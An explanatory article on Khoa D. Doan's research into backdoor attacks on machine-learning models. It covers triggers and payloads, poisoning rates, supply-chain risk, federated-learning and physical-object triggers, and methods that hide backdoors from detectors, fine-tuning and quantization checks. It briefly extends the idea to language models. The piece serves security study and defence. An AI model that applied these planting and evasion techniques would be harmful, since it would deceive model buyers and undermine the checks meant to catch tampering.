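# Khoa D. Doan on backdoors as a risk to model security and trust

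## What a backdoor is and where Doan has written and spoken about it

Khoa D. Doan is a computer scientist at VinUniversity in Hanoi who has studied backdoors in machine-learning models since 2021. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a secret signal. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify staff correctly for years but admit any stranger who wears a particular pair of glasses.

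Together, the papers Doan has co-written form an argument about trust. Most developers take data, trained models or computing services from outside suppliers, any of whom could plant a backdoor. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor almost by definition, and the specialised checks that researchers have designed do not detect it reliably.

### The definition

Much of this research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Call the picture x, its correct label y and the classifier f. In the notation of Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, a paper that Doan wrote with two colleagues at Baidu Research, a classifier with a backdoor behaves like this:

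f(x) = y  and  f(T(x)) = η(y)

The first equation covers normal pictures, which the classifier labels correctly. In the second, T is a function that makes a small change, called the trigger, to a picture. The function η (eta) takes the correct label and returns the one the attacker wants. The payload is what the model does once triggered. The terms "trigger" and "payload" come from research on malware and on hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in chips.

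Early triggers were plainly visible patches of pixels. Researchers then tried blending in a second image, imitating a reflection on glass, bending the picture slightly or changing a single pixel. In *Marksman Backdoor*, a second neural network generates faint noise tailored to each picture, with a limit on how much any pixel can change.

Payloads vary too. In an "all-to-one" attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, η is constant, so every triggered digit is classified as, say, 7. In a common "all-to-all" attack, η moves each label to the next digit, so a triggered 3 is classified as 4 and a triggered 9 as 0. In both cases, the attacker fixes each digit's wrong label in advance. Doan and colleagues removed that limit with a trigger function that takes the desired label c as a second input. The classifier learns f(T(c, x)) = c for every c, so the attacker can choose the wrong label when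 using the backdoor.

An attacker can plant a simple backdoor by replacing some of the training pairs (x, y) with (T(x), η(y)). Training then adjusts the model's parameters as usual to minimize the total error over all the examples. That total counts clean pictures with their correct labels and triggered pictures with the attacker's labels in the same way, so the model learns both labelings. An attacker with more access can also interfere with the training process or edit the finished parameters.

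Researchers first defined backdoors for small image classifiers, but the definition still applies to newer kinds of models. *Backdoors on LLMs*, a set of 2025 slides from Singapore Management University, applies it to language models, and *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) applies it to models that handle images and text together. In both works, the backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger and carries out a predetermined behaviour with it. The payload can now be any output the attacker has trained into the model, not just a wrong label.

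### Measuring a backdoor

The two equations describe a perfect backdoor. Real ones fail on some inputs, so researchers report two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The attack success rate should leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, since the model would give them that label anyway. Doan and colleagues try each test picture with every label except its true one.

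A third number, the poisoning rate, describes the attacker's effort. It is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

These numbers trade off against one another, as the experiments in *Marksman Backdoor* on a standard collection of German traffic signs show. For comparison, the team built a cruder attack with a different visible patch for each target label. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the patches worked on 99.3% of attempts, but clean accuracy fell by about five points, to 94.3%. At 10%, clean accuracy fell by only about three points, but the attack success rate dropped to 37.6%. The generated noise largely avoided this trade-off, reaching 99.9% success for a loss of 0.1 points at the 50% rate and 99.7% for a loss of one point at the 10% rate.

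Those results make the new method look somewhat better than it is. The patches had to carry a separate payload for every class of sign, which is much harder than the usual task of forcing one wrong answer, so their failure at 10% does not show that patches are weak in general. The attacker in the main experiments also has full access to the model during training, and an outsider would find it hard to alter a tenth of a training set unnoticed.

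### An invented example

Suppose a company buys a traffic-sign classifier from a supplier who has planted a backdoor in it. The trigger is a small yellow square, and the payload is the answer "speed limit 80". The table compares this classifier with the one the supplier would have delivered without the backdoor. All figures in this example are invented.

| Invented test | Untampered classifier | Classifier with backdoor |
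|---|---:|---:|
| Normal signs read correctly, out of 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,750 |
| Other signs with the yellow square read as "speed limit 80", out of 1,000 | 2 | 990 |

Clean accuracy has dropped from 98.0% to 97.5%, and the attack success rate is 99%. But the company has a standard test set of normal signs and doesn't know that yellow squares matter, so the only number in the table it can fill in is the 9,750.

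The company would have little reason to suspect tampering from the 97.5% figure, because it has no untampered version to compare, and two honest suppliers can easily differ by half a point if they trained for different lengths of time or on different photographs. A statistician who had both classifiers would notice the gap, since chance alone moves an accuracy near 98% by only about 0.14 points on a test of this size. A bigger test set wouldn't help the company, because it would only measure the 97.5% more precisely. The half-point loss is invented but plausible. It falls between the losses of 0.1 and one point in the German traffic-sign experiments, which correspond to about 10 and 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 signs, compared with 50 here.

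Accuracy is averaged over the test set, which contains no triggered pictures, so even a perfect score would not rule out a backdoor. Two classifiers can agree on all 10,000 test signs and still disagree on every sign with a yellow square. If ten signs in the test set happened to have such a square, the backdoor would add at most ten errors, or 0.1 percentage points, and they would look like ordinary mistakes. A good score is therefore evidence that the first equation, f(x) = y, holds, but almost no evidence about the second.

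Guessing is not a practical way to find the trigger. A patch of three by three pixels in standard digital colour can take about 10^65 different forms, not counting its position in the image. This count overstates the difficulty, because a model may also respond to similar patches, and researchers have built tools that search for triggers computationally. But a company does not run these specialised security checks when it measures a model's accuracy.

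### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Two other attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an untouched model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a weakness left by ordinary training. With a backdoor, the attacker first changes the model so that it learns to respond to a trigger. Replacing the company's classifier with an untampered one would stop the yellow square from working, as the 2 in the table indicates, but the new classifier would have adversarial examples of its own. *Co-organized NeurIPS Workshop*, a web page by Doan's fellow organiser Haripriya Harikumar, names adversarial and backdoor attacks as separate security problems.

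The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is less clear when the trigger is noise that a network has learned to generate. Doan and colleagues trained a noise generator alongside one classifier, then used it to poison the training data of another with a different design. On the traffic signs, the second classifier reached 97.3% clean accuracy and a 99.7% attack success rate. They conjecture that training the generator resembles a search for adversarial examples, which often carry over from one network to another. They still distinguish the two because the attacker keeps the generator secret. That seems a weak reason. A better one is that the second classifier was also trained on poisoned pictures, so the attacker had changed the model and not just the input. Testing the same triggered pictures on a classifier trained only on clean data would show how much of the effect comes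 from the backdoor.

Backdoors are also related to ordinary poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse across the board, for instance by scrambling labels until a sign classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 85%. A standard test catches this immediately because it measures performance on normal inputs, where the damage occurs. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead needs accuracy on clean inputs to stay high, since a poor model would never reach the users the attacker wants to deceive.

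"Poisoning" can refer to a method or to an aim, because altering training data is also a common way to plant a backdoor. *Marksman Backdoor* uses the word both ways within a few lines. It lists poisoning attacks and backdoor attacks as separate threats, then describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data.

### Doan's career and the record of his views

Doan came to security from other parts of computing. According to VinUniversity's *Khoa D. Doan, PhD*, he earned a master's degree at the University of Maryland in 2015 and a doctorate in computer science at Virginia Tech in 2021. He had also worked as a software engineer, on large-scale computing projects at NASA and as a data scientist at advertising companies such as Criteo. He then became a researcher at Baidu Research, the Chinese internet company's American laboratory. He is now an assistant professor of computer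 science, according to VinUniversity's newer staff page, *Đoàn Đăng Khoa*.

His thesis was about using generative models, which learn to produce new data, to find similar items quickly in large collections. The noise generator in *Marksman Backdoor* is also a generative model, so the attack work drew on skills he already had. Security has remained one of several interests. ML Anthology's *Doan, Khoa D*, a publication list that runs to 2026, also includes papers on hidden marks in machine-written text, the discovery of scientific equations and three-dimensional shapes.

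Papers are the largest part of the record. The dblp bibliography page *Khoa D. Doan* lists fifteen distinct works up to May 2025 with "backdoor" or "backdooring" in the title. The first two are from 2021. In LIRA, the attacker learns the trigger and poisons the model at the same time. The other paper is about hiding the attack inside the network as well as in the image. Judging by the titles, eleven works present attacks and one presents a defence for vision transformers, a type of image model. The others are a survey, a method for producing test data, and a paper that uses a backdoor to extract concepts. Four of the fifteen, including the survey, deal with federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model while keeping their data private.

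So Doan's work on backdoors consists mostly of building attacks. This is normal in security research, where researchers usually prove that a weakness exists by demonstrating a working attack. The papers show that such attacks are possible under stated conditions, but experiments of this kind cannot measure how often anyone carries them out.

Doan's thesis is the only entry on dblp that he wrote alone. He is first author on the four earliest backdoor works (the two from 2021, *Marksman Backdoor* and the defence), and other people are first authors on the eleven that followed. A claim in these papers belongs to the team that signed it, so it would be wrong to treat every sentence as his personal opinion.

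The same goes for the two workshops. The first, "Backdoors in Deep Learning: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", was part of NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning. *Backdoors in Deep Learning*, by Doan, Saha and colleagues, lists a committee of ten, with Doan first. The workshop's site, NeurIPS (2023), gives their affiliations, which include the University of Maryland, Cornell Tech and Deakin University in Australia. The full-day event was scheduled for 15 December 2023, according to Harikumar (2023), in *[Call For Papers] Deadline Extended*. Doan (2023), in *[CFP] Backdoors in Deep Learning*, had invited submissions that August on behalf of the organising committee.

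He did the same in May 2025 for a second workshop, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. Doan (2025), in *[CFP] Data in Generative Models* calls it a second edition, though its title no longer mentioned backdoors. The workshop's site, ICML (2025), also describes it as building on the 2023 event.

Doan spoke in his own name on 19 July 2025, the day of the second workshop. The programme lists him for five minutes of *Welcome Remarks* in the morning and, at the end of the afternoon, ten minutes to present the *Best Paper Awards* and five for *Concluding Remarks*. ICML lists videos of the two afternoon items, but its pages have no transcript for any of the three. There are also conference slides for the 2021 and 2022 papers and a recording for one of the 2021 papers. The following account of his views relies on written material, mainly the co-authored papers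 and the two workshop calls.

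## The supply-chain argument about borrowed models and data

The case for worrying about backdoors starts from the way companies obtain their models. Doan and colleagues set it out in one paragraph of the call for the 2023 workshop, and the introductions to several of Doan's papers repeat parts of it. Written out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Collecting data and training a model cost so much that many people and companies use models or training data from third parties.
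2. A malicious third party can put a backdoor in the model, or poison the data, before delivery.
3. The resulting model behaves normally without the trigger, and neural networks are too opaque for the buyer to find the problem by looking inside.
4. A buyer can therefore put a tampered model to work without knowing it.

The organisers concluded that this threat "seriously damages the safety and trustworthiness of AI development". They gave the attacker's motive only as "illegal benefits". In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan and colleagues added that trained models have become attractive targets because making them takes so much computing power, labelled data and expertise.

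Developers depend on outsiders for access to data as well as to save money. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu et al., 2024), a paper with Doan as last author, gives the example of a plant classifier that needs pictures from several countries. It also mentions sensitive data that only the provider may see. A richer developer would still need other people's data in both cases, so the argument holds even if training becomes cheap.

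A reviewer who reads an ordinary program line by line may find a rule such as "if there is a yellow square, answer 80". A network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on millions of parameters at once. But this opacity only protects an attacker who delivers a finished model. A company that buys training data can look at the pictures, and a company that combines other people's model updates can at least compare them.

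### Control of the whole training run

The attacker in *Marksman Backdoor* has the most power. They train the model, plant the backdoor and deliver the model to users, who may run security checks on it.

Doan and colleagues ran the attack on four standard image datasets. The table compares their results for the generated noise at a poisoning rate of 10% with those for the cruder patch attack.

| Image collection | Clean accuracy lost to generated noise | Success of generated noise | Success of patches |
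|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.6 points | 100.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 0.5 points | 100.0% | 48.7% |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 1.0 points | 99.7% | 37.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 0.4 points | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The last row shows the most impressive result. With 199 possible wrong answers for every picture, the patches did no better than guessing, while the generated noise almost always succeeded. On the digits and on CIFAR-10, its success rate was at least 99.7% for every target class, not just on average.

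The buyer receives only the finished model, so an attacker who runs the training could alter half the pictures without anyone seeing them. A poisoning rate of 10% is therefore little sign of restraint. The rate matters to this attacker only through its effect on the model's accuracy on clean pictures.

Full access to training is a strong assumption for an outsider, who would have to break into a company's training run, but a supplier who trains and sells models already has that access. The main results therefore apply quite directly to downloaded models and outsourced training, and much less to a company that trains its own model on data from elsewhere.

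Doan and colleagues' experiment with reusing a finished noise generator against other classifiers applies to that second company. They used two network designs on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and the attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time in all eight combinations.

This answers half of the objection, because the attacker no longer needs to control the training process or know the design of the victim's network. But the attacker still needs pictures from every class to train the generator, and still has to get relabelled pictures into the victim's training set. A buyer who looks through the data could notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80", however faint the noise on it.

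### Data for a single class

A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so wrong labels can't give it away. In *Wicked Oddities*, the attacker is one of many data suppliers and provides pictures for only one class. Suppose a company builds a face-recognition system by asking each employee for photographs. A malicious employee could tamper with their own photographs, correctly labelled with their own name, so that the system later identifies anyone carrying the trigger as that employee. The attacker knows nothing about the network, the training process or the other employees' pictures. As far as Nguyen and colleagues know, no earlier work on data poisoning had assumed such a constrained attacker.

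Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. If a picture labeled "dog" shows an ordinary dog, the classifier can learn the label from the dog, and training puts little weight on the trigger. The team proposed placing the trigger on unusual pictures, whose ordinary features are less useful for learning the label. An attacker can find these pictures with a public model trained on other images, without needing the rest of the training set.

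On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 10% of one class, or 500 of the 50,000 pictures. With a patch as the trigger, picking untypical pictures instead of random ones raised the attack success rate from 45% to about 92%. The rate rose from 61% to between 81% and 85% with faint stripes, and from 38% to between 53% and 61% with a blended-in second image. With only 250 altered pictures, the patch still reached 86% to 90%. Clean accuracy was around 94% to 95%, close to the level with random selection.

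The results were weaker on traffic signs. With 10% of the class altered, the patch worked on at most 11% of attempts against the same type of network, and with 20% altered it peaked at 21%. The stripes worked on about 57% of attempts, but they had already reached 48% with random selection. The method that uses a public model did produce the consistent gains on traffic signs that Nguyen and colleagues describe, but their other method, which trains a substitute classifier on unrelated pictures, did worse than random selection in several tests.

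They point out that traffic signs look unlike the general photographs used to train the public models, and that some signs are much more common than others in the dataset. The difference in images can't be the main problem for the patch, because random selection uses no public model and still reached only 6%. The amount of poison may matter more, since a tenth of the chosen sign class is only 0.38% of the whole training set, compared with 1% for CIFAR-10.

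So a supplier with data from a single class can be dangerous, but the evidence is uneven. An attacker who can try several times at a door camera might accept a success rate near 50%, but probably not one of 6% or 10%.

### One participant in federated learning

Federated learning gives the attacker a different kind of access. A central server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each one trains it on private data and returns an update, meaning the changes to the parameters. In the simplest version the server averages the K updates it gets back:

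new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / K

In federated learning, the server by design never sees the participants' data, which gives an attacker an opening. But the server averages the participants' updates, which dilutes the influence of any one participant. If ten participants contribute to each round and the attacker joins every tenth round, only one update in a hundred is malicious. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a 2024 journal article by Doan and five colleagues, surveys these attacks and the defences against them.

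*IBA* ("irreversible backdoor attack"), a 2023 paper by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, including Doan, tested an attacker in roughly this position. The attacker controls one participant, which joins every tenth round, and cannot see anyone else's data or updates, but thoroughly understands the server and all its defences. The attack combines a noise generator like Marksman's with malicious updates that stay close to the shared model and concentrate on parameters that honest participants seldom change.

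With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 87% of attempts on CIFAR-10, 94% on Tiny ImageNet and 99% on handwritten digits. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6 points, respectively. The team then removed the attacker and let the honest participants continue training. After 250 more rounds, the CIFAR-10 success rate had fallen only from 87.5% to 83.2%. Over the same period, the success rate of an older attack, which splits a visible patch among four malicious participants, fell from 69.6% to 42.6%.

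The backdoor was durable, but "irreversible" is too strong a word for a test of 250 rounds in which nobody tried to remove it. Two defences had some effect. Krum, which keeps only the update most similar to the others, held the basic attack's success rate to 27% on CIFAR-10 and a more elaborate version's to 66%. Robust learning rate (RLR), which adjusts each parameter's learning rate according to the direction in which participants want to move it, held the basic attack to 64% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on the digits. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that either defence is practical because both reduce normal accuracy. Krum reduced it by under three points on CIFAR-10, which a hospital might readily accept, but RLR's reduction of about nine points on the digits is harder to accept.

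Results like these depend heavily on the experimental set-up, so it helps to compare attacks under the same conditions. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this in *BackFed*. Doan is one of its four authors, and three of the four had also worked on *IBA*. They warn that *IBA* could badly delay a round of training, because the attacker has to train the noise generator until it reaches a set success rate. They also found mistakes in other teams' code. One rival attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and it became much weaker once they fixed this.

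In the benchmark's main tests, the attacker controls 10% of the participants and does not know how the server combines updates. The server picks participants at random. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack.

| How the server combines updates | Fixed patch | Patch split among attackers | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 37.8% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
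| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 23.4% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

The split patch shows how much an unrealistic assumption can exaggerate an attack's strength. Its inventors had found it stronger than a single patch, but they had all the malicious participants join in the same rounds. When participants were selected at random, it was weaker, and it hardly worked on a collection of handwriting from 3,550 writers.

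*IBA* still worked under the changed conditions, and even Krum no longer slowed it down, probably partly because this attacker controls far more participants. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 participants is ten, which gives an average of one malicious update per round, whereas the 2023 attacker had one every tenth round. In the handwriting collection, 10% would mean hijacking 355 writers' devices. Dao and colleagues made the timing of attacks more realistic but assumed a generous number of attackers.

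They also noticed that on CIFAR-10 the *IBA* noise could fool the shared model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. This complicates the comparison because much of the noise's effect came from adversarial examples. The 2023 paper reports a success rate of 9.5% for a model under no attack. That is about the share of pictures you would expect to belong to the target class, so the trigger in that baseline probably had not yet adapted to the model.

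If noise fools an untampered model 60% of the time, a company cannot solve the problem by choosing honest participants, and the 100% in the table overstates what the tampering added. That effect may also help explain why the backdoor seemed to last so long after the attacker left. The same doubt applies to Marksman, whose generator works in a similar way.

A later benchmark, *BackDFL* (2026), covers a variant of federated learning in which participants exchange updates without a central server. *IBA* succeeded at least half the time in 75% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data distribution, compared with 35% for A3FL. Every defence failed on CIFAR-10, where the success rate was always above 67%. On traffic signs, six defences kept the rate below 10% when all participants held similar data, but with one of the six, a variant of Krum, it rose to 84% when their data differed. As in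 *Wicked Oddities*, CIFAR-10 was easier to attack than the traffic signs, so results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to results on other datasets.

### Triggers in front of a camera

All the triggers described so far are changes to a digital image. An attacker who uploads a file to a website can easily make such changes. But a car or door camera classifies its own pictures at once, leaving no time to edit them, and blur or poor light could spoil a faint pattern. Yang, La and colleagues (2023), with Doan as last author, raise this objection in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* and look at ordinary objects as triggers instead.

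Such experiments are rare because they need so many photographs. Someone would have to take 65,000 pictures containing the trigger object to poison 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images. The team instead used image generators to add a tennis ball or a book to existing pictures, or to create new pictures containing the object. They trained classifiers to tell apart dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, with "dog" as the label the attacker wanted the trigger to produce, and tested the classifiers on real photographs from several devices.

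When the team edited 5% of the training pictures, a real tennis ball triggered the backdoor in 80.5% of the photographs and a real book did so in 66.5%, which are fairly high rates for objects that anyone can carry. The book did worse than it had on edited test pictures, perhaps because books vary more in colour and thickness than tennis balls do.

The wholly generated pictures gave a higher success rate for the tennis ball, between 86% and 95%. But the result is hard to use because clean accuracy fell from above 99% on test images to about 56% to 61% on real photographs. A buyer who tried this model on a few dozen photographs would reject it. A classifier this inaccurate must also mislabel some cats and chairs as dogs when no ball is present, so the success rate partly reflects ordinary mistakes. With the edited pictures, clean accuracy fell less, from about 94% to around 80%. Yang and colleagues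 attribute this drop to differences between the training images and real photographs.

Everyday objects used as triggers can also appear in pictures by chance. The team recommends a trigger that fits moderately well with the subject, since a rare object would look odd in the training data and a very common one would set off the backdoor too often. Even a moderately common object could expose the attack. Suppose a tenth of the pictures in a company's test set contain a book, four fifths of those are not dogs, and the backdoor works on 70% of them. Accuracy would then fall by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 5.6 percentage points. A standard test would show that loss but not its cause.

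Other groups have also made physical triggers work. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes experiments that used sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts as triggers. These triggers were highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The objection about cameras is therefore a reason to expect lower success rates, but it doesn't rule the attack out.

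Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) try to combine a physical trigger with correct labels in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Doan's most recent paper on the subject. Their attack makes imperceptible changes to a small number of training pictures from the target class. The trigger object never appears in these pictures, yet the real object activates the backdoor later. A buyer who looked through the pictures would find the right name on every face and no suspicious glasses. The researchers tested the attack on photographs they had collected of faces and animals, and it outperformed attacks that use wrong labels in the cases where the backdoor had to generalise most to real scenes.

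## The contest between hidden triggers and defences

Besides measuring accuracy, a buyer who suspects a backdoor can use tools that search the model for likely triggers, look for odd patterns inside the network, or retrain it to erase any backdoor. The supply-chain argument holds only if these tools are unreliable. In several papers, Doan tries to show that they are, by finding the assumption behind a defence and building a backdoor that violates it.

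### Hidden from people

In 2021, a year before Marksman, Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, used the same kind of generated noise as a trigger:

T(x) = x + g(x),  with |g(x)| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here g(x) is the noise and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed, which the team set at 0.005. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about one of the 255 steps an ordinary image file can record. When every triggered picture had the same target label, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets later used for Marksman, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an untampered classifier.

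The team tested whether people could see the noise by explaining the attack to 40 participants, then asking each to judge whether 50 traffic-sign pictures were genuine. Of these, 25 were originals and 25 were triggered copies. Participants were wrong 50.4% of the time for LIRA, compared with 28.0% for WaNet, the best earlier method, which bends the picture slightly, and less than 8% for three older attacks. They called 60.8% of LIRA's triggered pictures genuine, but also 60.0% of the originals, so they were guessing.

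This is good evidence that the noise is invisible. As with Marksman, though, invisible noise does not hide wrong labels in training data. Invisibility matters most when someone checks the pictures sent to a system already in use.

LIRA also got past two standard automatic checks. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that would make the model give that label to other pictures, and it flags the model if one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest. LIRA's noise covers the whole picture, and its score stayed below the threshold on all four datasets. STRIP alters an incoming picture, for instance by laying another image over it, and treats a label that hardly ever changes as a sign of a trigger. LIRA's noise fits only one picture, so the overlay probably breaks it, and the labels varied about as much as they did for clean pictures.

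Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a patch, so LIRA's success against it doesn't show that whole-picture noise is undetectable in general. However, Riaz and Yu found in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer detectors all became less effective when a backdoor worked only some of the time. Their tests included LIRA and WaNet.

A defender can also skip detection and try to remove the trigger from every incoming picture. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) shrinks the picture, then enlarges it with a network trained to restore natural detail. If the label doesn't change, it filters out one band of fine or coarse detail at a time. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its parameters. The table shows how LIRA performed against the better of Lite-BD's two versions and three other defences of this kind.

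| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0% | 94.1% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| ShrinkPad | 17.0% | 73.8% | 52.4% | 12.2% |
| ZIP | 10.2% | 87.5% | 24.6% | 93.7% |
| SampDetox | 4.2% | 78.3% | 15.2% | 88.8% |
| Lite-BD | 1.4% | 88.7% | 51.5% | 92.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by about five points. On traffic signs, it still let through half the attempts. SampDetox did better on traffic signs but took about nine seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car, while Lite-BD took less than a fifth of a second.

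Some of these defences did worse against BadNets, the original and crudest attack, than against LIRA, so a trigger that people can't see isn't necessarily hard to remove. On CIFAR-10, BadNets' visible patch still succeeded 100% of the time against ZIP and 98.8% of the time against SampDetox. Miah and Bi suggest that the image-restoring networks in both defences rebuilt the patch, which was six pixels wide.

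### Hidden inside the network

A classifier reduces a picture to a list of numbers, its latent representation, just before it chooses a label. Some defences look for backdoors in these numbers. Among the pictures that a model labels "7", the real sevens and the triggered threes got that label for different reasons, so their numbers may form two separate groups. Activation clustering looks for such groups. Spectral signatures, another method, finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and flags the pictures that stand out along it.

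LIRA probably leaves a detectable trace inside the network. In *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, also from 2021, Doan, Lao and Li tested a similar attack and found that clean and triggered images formed clearly separate groups inside the network, even though the trigger noise was invisible in the picture. Their new attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, is designed to remove this trace by making the two groups overlap.

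The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one group would have to move to match the other. With one number per picture, the distance is found by sorting both lists, comparing them position by position, and taking the square root of the average squared difference. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 differ by 3 at every position, so the distance is 3. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 differ by 1 at the last position only, so the distance is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

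A latent representation in these experiments can have 512 numbers, so there is no single order in which to sort the pictures. Doan and colleagues therefore measure the distance along one line for each class, using the directions in which the classifier itself scores the classes, and combine the results:

D = √[(W₁² + W₂² + … + W_C²) / C]

C is the number of classes, and W₁ is the distance along the line for the first class. CIFAR-10 needs only ten lines, whereas the usual method, choosing lines at random, needs 1,000 to 10,000. The noise generator must then both keep D small and produce the attacker's label.

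The team measured the remaining separation between clean and triggered pictures with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when a clustering program sorts the two perfectly and about 0 when it does no better than chance. BadNets scored at least 0.98 in all four combinations of network and dataset. Wasserstein Backdoor scored below 0.04 in three of them and 0.10 in the fourth, and it succeeded on at least 99.7% of attempts in each. An earlier attack with the same aim scored up to 0.64 and succeeded on only 74% to 96% of attempts. Spectral signatures did not clearly separate 500 triggered pictures from 5,000 clean ones either.

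These are strong results against the two defences, but ten lines cannot capture every difference between two groups of points in 512 dimensions. Even when D is small, a detector that checks other directions might still tell the groups apart. Buyers who hold only clean pictures have a more basic difficulty, because they have no second group to find. Latent-space checks are more useful to someone who has the poisoned training data or keeps a record of the inputs to a running system.

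Doan and colleagues write that defences are "often circumvented by subsequent adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed to defeat a known defence. Wasserstein Backdoor is an example. The attackers had read about activation clustering, whose inventors could not have prepared for Wasserstein Backdoor. Whoever moves last has this advantage, and Lite-BD had it over LIRA five years later, though Miah and Bi did not include Wasserstein Backdoor among their ten attacks.

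### Hidden from clean-up

A buyer can remove a backdoor without finding it. Neural networks tend to lose behaviour that further training doesn't reinforce, so fine-tuning the model, or training it a little more, on clean data can erase the link between trigger and payload. In tests in *NT-ML* (2025), six clean-up methods, including plain fine-tuning, reduced WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92% to about 1% or less, while clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 6.3 points. On traffic signs, four of the methods worked about as well, but plain fine-tuning left a success rate of 30%. Removal can therefore be easy even when a backdoor evades detection, as WaNet did with Neural Cleanse.

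In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), Pham, Ta and colleagues, with Doan as last author, prepared models so that later training on clean data had little effect on the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, three clean-up methods cut the success rate of an ordinary patch attack to between 0.2% and 3.1%, while the best resilient versions stayed at 100%.

The effect was weaker on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten classes, where the resilient patch backdoor kept a success rate of 70% to 88%. These figures are harder to interpret because the same clean-up methods reduced the clean accuracy of the ordinary backdoored model from about 90% to between 37% and 51%, a loss no sensible defender would accept. Gentler settings might have made the test fairer. Pham and colleagues tested four older types of trigger, not LIRA. They urged other researchers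 to develop countermeasures.

Fine-tuning is less reliable than a single experiment suggests, even against a backdoor that is not resilient. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10 in two set-ups. It removed the backdoor in all eleven runs of one set-up but only one of eight runs of the other. The set-ups differed in network design and poisoning rate, among other things.

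Compression gives an attacker another way to avoid clean-up. Companies often store a model's parameters with fewer bits, a process called quantization, so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. This rounding changes every parameter slightly, and an attacker can arrange for those changes to switch on a dormant backdoor. A defender who checks only the original model can therefore miss it. In a replication of an earlier attack, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports success rates above 90% on CIFAR-10 after compression from 32 to 8 bits, using prepared models that were not vulnerable at full precision.

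The earlier attacks required full access to the model. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which Doan co-wrote, describes an attack that uses only poisoned data and requires no knowledge of the victim's model. The threat therefore comes from people who supply data as well as those who supply models.

Testing the compressed copy, which is the one the company will run, is an obvious precaution but may not be enough. For this reason, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), subtitled "How Model Compression Breaks Backdoor Defenses", examines defences on compressed models. Other researchers have tried to remove the dormant backdoors. Li, Cai and colleagues proposed a defence in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), published the same year as Huynh and colleagues' attack, and *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) offers another.

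### A defence for vision transformers

Doan has worked on the other side as well. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, first showed that these models were at least as vulnerable to backdoors as older image classifiers. They then used the squares to catch triggered pictures:

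1. The defender takes a small set of clean pictures, fewer than 1,000. For each picture, they repeatedly delete some squares at random, separately shuffle the squares, and count how often each change alters the model's label.
2. They set two limits from these counts. The limit for deletion is high, at the 90th percentile, and the limit for shuffling is low, at the 10th.
3. They put each new picture through the same changes. They flag it if deletion alters the label more often than the first limit allows, or if shuffling alters it less often than the second.

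Suppose a patch makes the model label a cat as "dog". Deleting a few squares of the image can disable the patch and change the label, but would seldom stop the model from recognising a real dog. If the trigger is instead blended into the whole picture, shuffling the squares makes a real dog unrecognisable, but the trigger still produces the label "dog".

The table gives the results for a standard vision transformer. BadNets is the patch trigger, and ReFool is a blended trigger that imitates a reflection on glass.

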